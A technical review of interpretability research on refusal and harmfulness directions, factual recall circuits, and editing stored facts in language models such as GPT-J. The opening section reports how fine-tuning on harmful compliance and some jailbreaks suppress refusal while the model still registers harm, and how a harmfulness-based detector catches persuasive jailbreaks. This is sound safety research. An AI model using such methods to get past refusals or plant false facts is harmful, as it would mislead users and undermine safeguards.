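Arditi and colleagues' experiment could not distinguish judging a request harmful from refusing it. Zhao and colleagues studied the two steps separately, using a harmfulness vector taken from the end of the instruction and a refusal vector taken from the end of the template. They found that adding either vector can make a model refuse a harmless request. In Llama-3 8B, the harmfulness vector produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal vector in up to 100%, though the harmfulness vector was much less effective in Llama-2 7B and Qwen2 7B. The two vectors point in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2 7B.

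Since both can cause a refusal, a refusal alone does not show whether the model's judgement of the request has changed. The researchers therefore also asked the model whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers.

For harmless requests, adding the refusal vector left the answer at "No", which proves little by itself because the unedited model also answers "No". Subtracting the vectors is more informative. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness vector changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal vector did not, so weakening the refusal signal did not make the model classify the request as harmless. For harmless requests, subtracting the refusal vector tended to change "No" to "Certainly". If the vector represented harm, subtracting it should have made "Certainly" less likely. The result makes more sense if the vector controls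 whether the model answers yes or no.

The test is weakened because Zhao and colleagues applied the two vectors at different tokens, so the comparison changes the position as well as the direction. They added the harmfulness vector only before the question about harm, but added the refusal vector to the whole prompt, including the template tokens, because it had almost no effect on the instruction alone. They also had to reword the question for different models, and they describe their findings as an existence proof. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, the decision to refuse also depends partly on that text.

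A model's response can also differ from its judgement of harmfulness without steering. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. It began to accept new harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for harmful requests almost as closely as before. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, reduced the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Rewording a request to make it more persuasive sometimes changed the harmfulness signal too.

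A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2 7B, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. The detector did much worse on types of harmful text that were missing from its examples, which limits how far the signal can be treated as a general judgement of harm.

The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Joad and colleagues found a wider spread among refusal directions, which is compatible with this high figure because their 11 categories included refusals unrelated to harm.

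Zhao and colleagues took requests involving hate, harassment and violence and tried to make Qwen2 7B answer that they were harmless. Subtracting the harmfulness vector for that category succeeded in every case, as did subtracting the one for adult content. The vector for political campaigning succeeded in only 32% of cases, and an average over all categories in 52%. Steering can therefore change the model's judgement of harm as well as its response, but changing the judgement depends more on using a vector that fits the subject than changing the response does.

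## How a model stores and recalls a fact

Recalling a fact depends on the subject far more than judging harm does. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a model must find, among all the associations in its weights, one that is irrelevant to almost every other prompt. Researchers have traced this process in several models by blocking or restoring parts of the computation. They broadly agree on the stages of recall, but nobody has worked out in detail how a trained model's weights store facts.

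### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) describe recall as a three-step process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly.

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the subject ends at the token "Tower". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the first position with access to the whole name. In the early layers, the MLPs at this position add information about the tower to the residual stream, until the vector represents many attributes, such as Paris, France and iron. Later words cannot influence this vector, so it is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its architect. Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation, "is located in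 the city of", to the final token, "of". In the upper layers, attention heads at "of" read from "Tower" and write the matching attribute, Paris, into the final position.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They measured what share of these also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". When the researchers set the MLP outputs at this token to zero for ten early layers in a row, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

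This is a loose measure. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers. So the experiment shows that related words gather at the end of the subject, but not that the model has retrieved a list of correct facts.

The researchers then stopped the final token from attending to chosen parts of the prompt over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the final position before the subject's attributes do. Some information may have moved between positions before the blocked layers, so these figures may understate how much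 the model depends on it.

For the last step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention component added at the final position. In 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 XL, the addition in at least one layer boosted the model's eventual answer more than any other token. The figure for the MLPs was 31.3%. When attention did this, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject, so the attention heads must have done more than copy whatever was already strongest there.

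Some attention heads seem to hold facts themselves. For 30.2% of these events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token in the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread across 150 heads. An MLP may supply most of the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, but an attention head could also connect "Tower" to "Paris".

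### Causal tracing

The focus on the last subject token goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses the same prompt for all three of its runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run. Writing P(o) for the probability of the correct object, the method compares two differences:

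total effect = P_clean(o) − P_noisy(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_noisy(o)

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at only the last subject token in layer 15 regained 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Activations at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

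At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs regained only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers also restored the residual stream at the subject while holding the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. This suggests that the MLPs between those layers turn a representation of the name into something the rest of the model can use to produce the answer.

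Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts and retrieve them at the last token of the subject. They also conjectured that any one of those layers could store any fact equally well.

Causal tracing supports the claim about position better than the claim about storage. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so restoring it shows where the information is at that point but not which weights supplied it. Like other tests of sufficiency, the method can also miss a component that works only in combination with others. Averaging can hide a lot of variation too. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the traces and found that many individual facts did not show a clear division into an early and a late site.

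Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes later experiments suggesting that editing weights outside the location identified by causal tracing can also change a fact. A successful edit therefore does not necessarily show where the model normally retrieves the fact.

Causal tracing also can't reveal much about how the model handles the relation, because the noise affects only the subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds the noise to the relation instead. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an MLP or attention output at the last token of the relation regained 2.23 points on average across layers, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. GPT-J gave a similar result, and Llama-2 7B showed the same pattern with tiny effects. However, the last token of the relation is also the last token of these prompts, where large effects are expected anyway.

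The second experiment by Liu and colleagues is more informative. For each relation, they collected 200 related words from the Wikidata database and counted how many of the top 50 tokens at the final position were among them. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Disabling the MLPs at the final position reduced the share much more than disabling attention. So the attributes of the Eiffel Tower build up at "Tower", while words that would suit the question, such as city names, seem to build up at "of". Liu and colleagues argue that accounts centred on the subject have neglected this second process.

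### Several routes to one answer

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the model combines the two sets of candidates into one answer largely by adding them up. Because the step from the residual stream to the logits is nearly linear, an experimenter can calculate how much each attention head or MLP directly raised the score of each token. Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's contribution according to the tokens it read from. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B.

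Some attention heads read almost entirely from the subject. One of them promotes "basketball" when the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, even if the question is which country he is from. Other heads read from the relation. After "has the capital city", they promote many cities, in much the same proportions for every country. Replacing the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts did not reduce performance on average, which confirms that these heads contribute little that is specific to the subject. A third group of heads reads from both the subject and the relation. The MLPs at the final token promote whole categories of answers.

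With invented logits for the Eiffel Tower prompt, the addition could look like this:

| Source of the contribution | Paris | France | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads and MLPs responding to the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only four tokens, the subject heads alone would give Paris and France a probability of 44% each, and the relation alone would give each of the three cities 32%. Together they would give Paris 71%, because it is the only token that both promote.

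Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must each directly raise the score of the correct answer, they must favour noticeably different sets of tokens, and their sum must favour the correct answer even where a single component would not. The second condition excludes cases where a model repeats the same contribution to become more confident.

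This revises part of Geva and colleagues' account, in which the final position uses the relation to select the right attribute. Some heads fetch attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt, and the relation contributes candidate answers of its own. But the evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, on which the model counted as correct if the answer was among its top ten tokens. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

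These routes run only from subject to object. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens a lookup that starts from A, not one that starts from B. Their evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a stored fact is an association the model can follow from one end and may be unable to follow from the other.

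### Inside the lookup

The least understood part of recall is what happens in the MLPs at the last subject token. Leaving out details such as normalisation, an MLP's output at one position is

m = σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + … + σ(k_n·x)v_n

Here x is the input, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron compares the input with its own vector k and, if the match is strong enough, adds its vector v to the residual stream, so researchers often describe an MLP as a memory with keys and values. In the simplest version, one neuron would have the Eiffel Tower as its key and Paris as its value.

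The knowledge neuron thesis is close to that version. As Niu and colleagues explain, Damai Dai and others proposed in 2022 that a handful of neurons, usually between two and five, express each fact. To find them, an experimenter scores each neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and adding up the effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ = P(w̄) − P(0)

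The experimenter keeps the neurons that score highly on most prompts for the same fact. In the procedure Niu and colleagues followed, the experimenter then adjusts the threshold for "most" until two to five neurons remain, so the small number is partly a result of the search method.

Niu and colleagues used the same search on grammar, and it worked just as well. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made other plural words less likely too, including "several" and "both". It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones. The neuron seemed to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

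Suppressing such neurons also had little effect, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's choices on four tests of determiner-noun agreement. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another group's finding that edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use that should not be called "knowledge".

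The low success rates are strong evidence that a few neurons do not hold a whole fact. They are much weaker evidence against the MLPs as a whole holding it, because many neurons could each contribute a little. The objection to the word "knowledge" is a separate issue, since a model can store a fact, in the narrow sense of an association in its weights, without meeting a philosopher's standard for knowledge. Knowledge neurons may still be useful as indicators. Wang, Chen and colleagues used them in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* to measure recall while models reasoned through questions, and report that strengthening recall improved the reasoning.

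In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task in which Pythia-2.8B had to name the sport (baseball, basketball or American football) that each of 1,500 athletes played. The first two attention layers bring the athlete's first name to the position of the surname, and five MLP layers then convert the combination into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. With the other components removed, the model still got 86% of a filtered set of athletes right.

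The researchers then tested two explanations of what those five layers do and found evidence against both. The first was that individual neurons detect a full name, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and write the sport in one step. But the neurons that contributed directly to the sport were already receiving input that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have begun combining them. The second was that the first few MLPs give each name an arbitrary code, which the later ones look up. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance on unfamiliar athletes until the lookup begins, but its accuracy improved steadily from the first of these layers onwards.

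After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, the team gave up on fully explaining the lookup, having found no single layer or set of neurons that performed it. They suspect there may be little to find, because memorised facts have no common rule for a network to use. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett played baseball. The failure doesn't prove this, because the five layers have about 10,000 neurons each, and 1,500 facts are too few to rule out many possible explanations of how they work.

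In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store a chosen set of facts as key-value pairs. This shows that an MLP can store facts in that form, but training may produce a much less tidy arrangement, and Dugan and colleagues say it is unclear how language models store facts.

### Do newer models work the same way?

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia, which are small and old by current standards. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated several of the tests on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model could complete. The models included some from the LLaMA and Qwen families and DeepSeek models built on them.

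Causal tracing on most of the GPT and LLaMA models gave the familiar result, with large effects from early MLPs at the last subject token. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on Qwen, early attention outputs at that token had large effects too. The researchers then restored the residual stream as before, but kept the most influential attention or MLP layers at their noisy values. If those layers matter, this should remove much of the benefit of restoring the residual stream. The results for four models were:

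| Model | Benefit lost with attention held noisy | Benefit lost with MLPs held noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLPs matter more than attention in every model, including the two where tracing had pointed to attention. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because when one path is blocked, information can take another. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many words related to the subject the model still produced. In the Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention substantially reduced this count. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

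Early attention in Qwen may matter because it assembles the subject's name, rather than because it stores facts. In the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia, early attention had to combine the parts of a name before the MLPs could look anything up. If Qwen works similarly, zeroing early attention would prevent recall because the MLPs would not receive the full name, and restoring the attention output would help for the same reason. This would also explain why the MLPs mattered so much in all four models. Choe and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between the two readings. Choe and colleagues mention the way a tokenizer splits subject names as one possible cause of the differences.

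The differences do not follow model families neatly either. LLaMA-3.2 3B depended on early attention in the final test, unlike LLaMA-3.1 8B, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The importance of the early layers at the last subject token is the finding from older models that carries over best. The relative roles of attention and MLPs appear to vary.

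### What "distributed" means

When a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the important steps mostly take place at the last tokens of the subject and the prompt, within certain ranges of layers. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one vector at the right place undid nearly half the damage caused by corrupting the subject. Researchers often call a model's facts distributed, meaning that they are spread across its components, but they did not find that a fact is everywhere in the network.

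A single vector can carry most of the information about a fact at one point in the computation, but multiple components produce it together. Several MLP layers build up the attributes at "Tower", and nobody has found a small group of neurons that does this alone. At the final position, several heads and MLPs each add to the score for Paris, and many of them would not be enough to make Paris the top answer on their own. The same components also help recall other facts.

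Refusal is easier to steer than facts because it involves the same kind of decision in every conversation, so an experimenter can add or erase the result without considering how the model arrived at it. Facts being distributed across the model does not explain the difference, because refusal is distributed too. Several attention heads contribute to the refusal direction, and independent directions can control refusal.

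Facts can also take the form of directions. In Pythia, a linear probe could read an athlete's sport from the vector at the end of the athlete's name, and other researchers have approximated the step from a subject to its attribute with a linear map. But all basketball players share the direction for "plays basketball", and a direction that promotes "Paris" would promote it for any question. The association between one subject and its attribute depends on how the weights respond to that subject's vector.

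Suppose a toy memory represents France and Japan as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its weight matrix W has v_Paris as its first column and v_Tokyo as its second. Multiplying W by the vector for France gives v_Paris, and multiplying it by the vector for Japan gives v_Tokyo. If an experimenter wants the model to answer "Rome" for France, they could add the steering vector v_Rome − v_Paris to every output. France would then produce v_Rome, but Japan would produce v_Tokyo + v_Rome − v_Paris, which is also shifted towards Rome. Adding the vector only at the token "France" would avoid this, but the experimenter would then be selecting the subject by choosing where to add the vector.

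Replacing the first column of W with v_Rome changes the answer for France but not for Japan. In a real model, the vectors for different subjects overlap, so no column is used only for France. A rank-one edit is meant to have the same effect by changing the matrix's output mainly for inputs that resemble one chosen subject.

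## Editing one fact with a linear change

A slightly different notation extends the toy memory for France and Japan to any number of facts. Let k₁ and k₂ be the vectors for France and Japan, called keys, and let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors for Paris and Tokyo, called values. The memory is then the matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Each term is a matrix that takes an input x and returns the value multiplied by the dot product of x with the key. If the keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles, then k₁·k₁ = k₂·k₂ = 1 and k₁·k₂ = 0. Multiplying W by the key for France therefore gives Wk₁ = v₁ (Paris), and multiplying it by the key for Japan gives Wk₂ = v₂ (Tokyo).

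### Constant shifts and keyed edits

An experimenter wants the memory to answer "Rome" for France. Write v₁* for the vector for Rome. As before, adding a steering vector b to every output would also shift the result for Japan, since the outputs become v₁ + b and v₂ + b. Replacing one column of W avoided this, and the general form of that edit adds a matrix to the memory:

W′ = W + (v₁* − v₁)k₁ᵀ

W′k₁ = v₁ + (v₁* − v₁) = v₁*

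W′k₂ = v₂ + 0 = v₂

Now France returns Rome and Japan still returns Tokyo. This is a rank-one edit, because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Whether the constant shift changes both answers depends on its size. Suppose the vectors for the three cities are orthonormal too, and the model names the city with the largest dot product. If b = 2(v₁* − v₁), Rome scores 2 for both countries, so both answers become Rome. If b = 0.75(v₁* − v₁), Rome beats Paris by 0.75 to 0.25 for France but loses to Tokyo by 0.75 to 1 for Japan. This smaller shift changes only the answer for France, but it would also change the answer to Rome for the Louvre, the Eiffel Tower and every other subject whose answer was Paris, because its effect depends on the old answer rather than the subject.

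In the toy memory, a steering vector is the same for every input, whereas each fact is retrieved only by its own key. A steering vector therefore cannot change one fact and leave all the others alone. This argument may extend to real models, but both premises need some qualification there.

### ROME

Meng and colleagues adapted the keyed edit for real models in a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME edits the MLP of one middle layer, where W is the matrix that converts the neurons' activities into the MLP's output. The key is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, so the method does not depend on a handful of neurons holding the fact.

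To move the Space Needle to Paris, Meng and colleagues first find its key. They run the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by the name, and average the neurons' activities at the last token of the name:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject and xⱼ is one of the N random texts. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

Next they use gradient descent to find the value, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the end of "Space Needle". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. The search runs through all the later, non-linear layers, so the choice of value is not linear even though the change to the weights is.

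The last step is to insert the pair. In a real layer the keys overlap, and the toy edit would leak. If another subject's key had a dot product of 0.6 with k₁, its output would move by 0.6(v₁* − v₁). ROME therefore looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns the new value for the chosen key and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ such that Ŵk* = v*

The columns of K and V are the layer's existing keys and values. The solution is

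Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ describes how the existing keys overlap, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. In the toy memory, C is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the edit above.

To see what C does, suppose the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Japan is (0.6, 0.8), which gives the overlap of 0.6. Then C⁻¹k₁ is (1, −0.75). Its dot product is 1 with the key for France and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the key for Japan, so the edit has its full effect on France and none on Japan, even though the keys overlap. Leakage is zero here because there are only two keys in two dimensions. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so some leakage is unavoidable and C can only limit the total.

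Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the unedited model assigns low probability. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old object is correct, and measures how often the model still gives the old object the higher probability.

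| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
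| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new answer, but the model then gave that answer for other subjects too. Limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on about half the paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. Its neighbourhood scores were below 100, but the unedited models also scored below 100, so the edit did not cause the whole shortfall.

These scores are lenient, though, because they only compare two possible answers. The size of the gap between the answers' probabilities is more informative. In GPT-2 XL, the new fact was noticeably weaker on paraphrases, where the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompt. The scores also don't measure whether the model would classify the new statement as true.

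Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The change carried over to prompts with new wording, and the model's description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same. But the model also made up a medical career for Curie, describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine. Edits work in only one direction. Changing the stored location of the Space Needle does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle, which fits the earlier evidence that models look facts up from the subject.

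### What the key picks out

In the Curie example, as in any ROME edit, the key selects a subject rather than a single fact. ROME computes the key at the subject's last token, so the words that follow cannot influence the key. The new value is therefore present for every question about that subject.

To measure the side effects of an edit, Liu and colleagues added unrelated facts about the edited subject to CounterFact and counted how often the model still ranked the correct answer above the edit's new object. The unedited models got these facts right, so a harmless edit would score 100. ROME scored 41.1 in GPT-2 XL, 48.5 in GPT-J and 53.6 in Llama-2 7B. When they edited GPT-2 XL to make the footballer Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, the model also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

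Some of ROME's successors keep the same position. MEMIT spreads the update over several layers and can insert many facts at once. PMET considers attention as well as the MLP when it computes the value. On unrelated facts, PMET scored 47.6 in GPT-2 XL and 55.6 in GPT-J, only slightly better than ROME.

Liu and colleagues proposed moving the edit. Their method, RETS, makes a rank-one change in a later layer and takes its key from the last token of the relation, where the model has read both parts of the question. An added term in the optimisation protects other subjects. For GPT-J, the results were:

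| Method | Paraphrase | Other subjects | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| RETS without the added term | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

An edit that uses a key from the relation leaves the subject's other attributes unchanged but affects other subjects, especially without the added term. It also generalises less well to new wordings. A stored fact joins a subject to a relation, and neither position seems to provide a key specific to that combination. This is consistent with the earlier account of recall, in which some components respond to the subject, some to the relation and some to both.

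### Steering at one token

Adding the same steering vector to every input may still affect some inputs differently from others, because later layers are non-linear. Suppose a later neuron fires only when its input exceeds 4, and that its input is 3 for France and 0 for Japan. Adding 2 to both inputs makes the neuron fire for France but not for Japan. A constant vector could therefore change a single fact in principle. To do this on purpose, an experimenter would need a vector that crosses the right threshold for one subject without crossing a harmful one for any of the thousands of others.

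A simpler way around the problem is to add the vector only where the subject appears. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, developed a method called REMEDI that changes the residual stream at one token in one layer:

h′ = h_entity + A·h_attr + b

Here h_attr is the model's average representation of a phrase such as "plays the oboe", and the matrix A and the vector b convert it into a usable edit. Training on 5,000 examples sets A and b once, for all entities and attributes. It rewards completions that fit the new attribute, so that "John went to work at" might continue with "the concert hall" after the edit. It also makes the old answer less likely and penalises changes to the model's predictions for the words between the entity and the answer.

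The added vector, A·h_attr + b, has no term for the entity. It is close to an ordinary steering vector for an attribute, and it applies to John because of the position where it is added. However, h_attr may contain some trace of the entity, because in the tests on stored facts the researchers computed it from a sentence that named the entity.

On 5,000 new CounterFact edits, REMEDI made GPT-J rank the new object above the old one 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for writing the new fact at the start of the prompt and 100% for ROME. REMEDI does not change other subjects' tokens, so it necessarily left those subjects unchanged. ROME's neighbourhood score was 79.1, and the REMEDI researchers attribute the missing 21% to the edit. That probably overstates the edit's effect, since GPT-J scored only 83.0 before any edit in Meng and colleagues' own tests.

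Editing one attribute with REMEDI can change other facts about the entity, apparently because the model adds attributes that usually accompany the new one. When the researchers used REMEDI to make opera the field of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, GPT-J called him a composer born in Venice. They also measured how similar the model's text about each entity was before and after an edit, with higher scores meaning more similar. REMEDI scored 24.8 and ROME 27.0, compared with 40.5 for stating the fact in the prompt.

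The same method can supply information that is missing from a prompt. GPT-J had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options. When the prompt gave only a first name, it was right 5% of the time, and adding a vector built from a sentence of the person's biography raised this to 66%. When the prompt already contained the sentence, the vector raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, so the model had been failing to use information in its prompt.

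REMEDI doesn't change the model's weights, so the stored fact remains and the old answer returns as soon as the experimenter stops adding the vector. Someone also has to find the right token each time, whereas ROME uses the key to identify it.

### From subject to object in one linear step

REMEDI learns its vectors by training. A separate study led by Hernandez derived them from the model's own computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how far a single linear step could replace everything that happens between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and the vector o from which the model predicts the object. For each relation r, such as "plays the instrument", they fitted an affine map:

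o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

W_r is estimated by measuring how a small change in each coordinate of s affects each coordinate of o, then averaging the results over eight examples. This average tends to underestimate the real change, so it is multiplied by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

They tested the maps on 47 relations, using only facts that the model could already complete and scoring only the first token of each answer. In GPT-J, the map's top prediction matched the model's 59% of the time on average, and it matched for most subjects in 48% of the relations. The match rate was 84% to 87% for countries' capitals, but only 41% to 46% for people's occupations. No linear method exceeded 6% for companies' chief executives, although GPT-J could correctly name dozens of them. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies were generally the hardest, perhaps because one linear map cannot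 capture so many possible answers.

Adding a constant vector to the subject's vector, a variant of the country-to-capital step from the start of this report, did worse than the affine map. The map improves on this by multiplying the subject's vector by a matrix, so the result depends on what the vector already contains.

Inverting the map gives a recipe for an edit. To make Miles Davis play the guitar, the researchers took o from a prompt about Davis and o′ from one about the guitarist Cat Stevens, and changed the vector at the end of Davis's name by

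Δs = W_r†(o′ − o)

The symbol † marks an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W_r, because an exact inverse would magnify noise in the weak ones. After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Across all the relations, the edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, with the layer and number of directions tuned for each relation. For the relations plotted in the paper, the edits worked about as well as replacing one subject's vector with another's, such as Davis's with that of Stevens.

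Edits succeeded more often than the maps correctly predicted the model's answers. To predict those answers, a map must be accurate for every subject, whereas an edit only has to push the vector far enough in a useful direction. A successful linear edit is therefore weaker evidence that the model's computation is linear than it first appears. Hernandez and colleagues checked for side effects mainly by reading the edited text, which remained fluent, and did not measure whether Davis's other attributes changed.

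The maps can also reveal a stored fact when a misleading prompt keeps the model from stating it. The researchers wrote prompts that made a false claim twice, such as that Oslo is the capital of England, and then asked about the same fact. Across 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject produced the true answer 54% of the time.

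### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME successfully edited facts at the layers causal tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm that those layers store the facts. If they do, the best layer to edit should vary from fact to fact with the tracing results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact with ROME at several layers and compared the edit's success at each layer with how much causal tracing had restored the correct answer's probability there.

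Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

The ease of the edits may partly explain this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, for other editing methods and for GPT-2 XL. It held when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen the original fact, where the storage site ought to matter most. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, a task that imitates tracing itself. Even then, it explained only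 about 3% more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose, for illustration, that five MLPs each add 1 to the score for Seattle, and an edit makes a sixth add 8 to the score for Paris. The model now answers "Paris", although the five contributions to Seattle remain. If that is what happens, an edit can succeed without replacing the stored fact, and we can infer little from its success about where the fact was stored. Tracing is still useful for choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works best at the last token of the subject, where tracing finds the strongest early effects.

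### What should change along with the fact

If Messi changes teams, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may have to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It has 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a low score can't be due to a failed edit or missing background knowledge.

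One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling. These are ROME's average scores in GPT-2 XL on four of the six tests:

| Test | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is now the new sibling's sibling | 26.5 |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 |
| Questions that describe the subject indirectly | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 |
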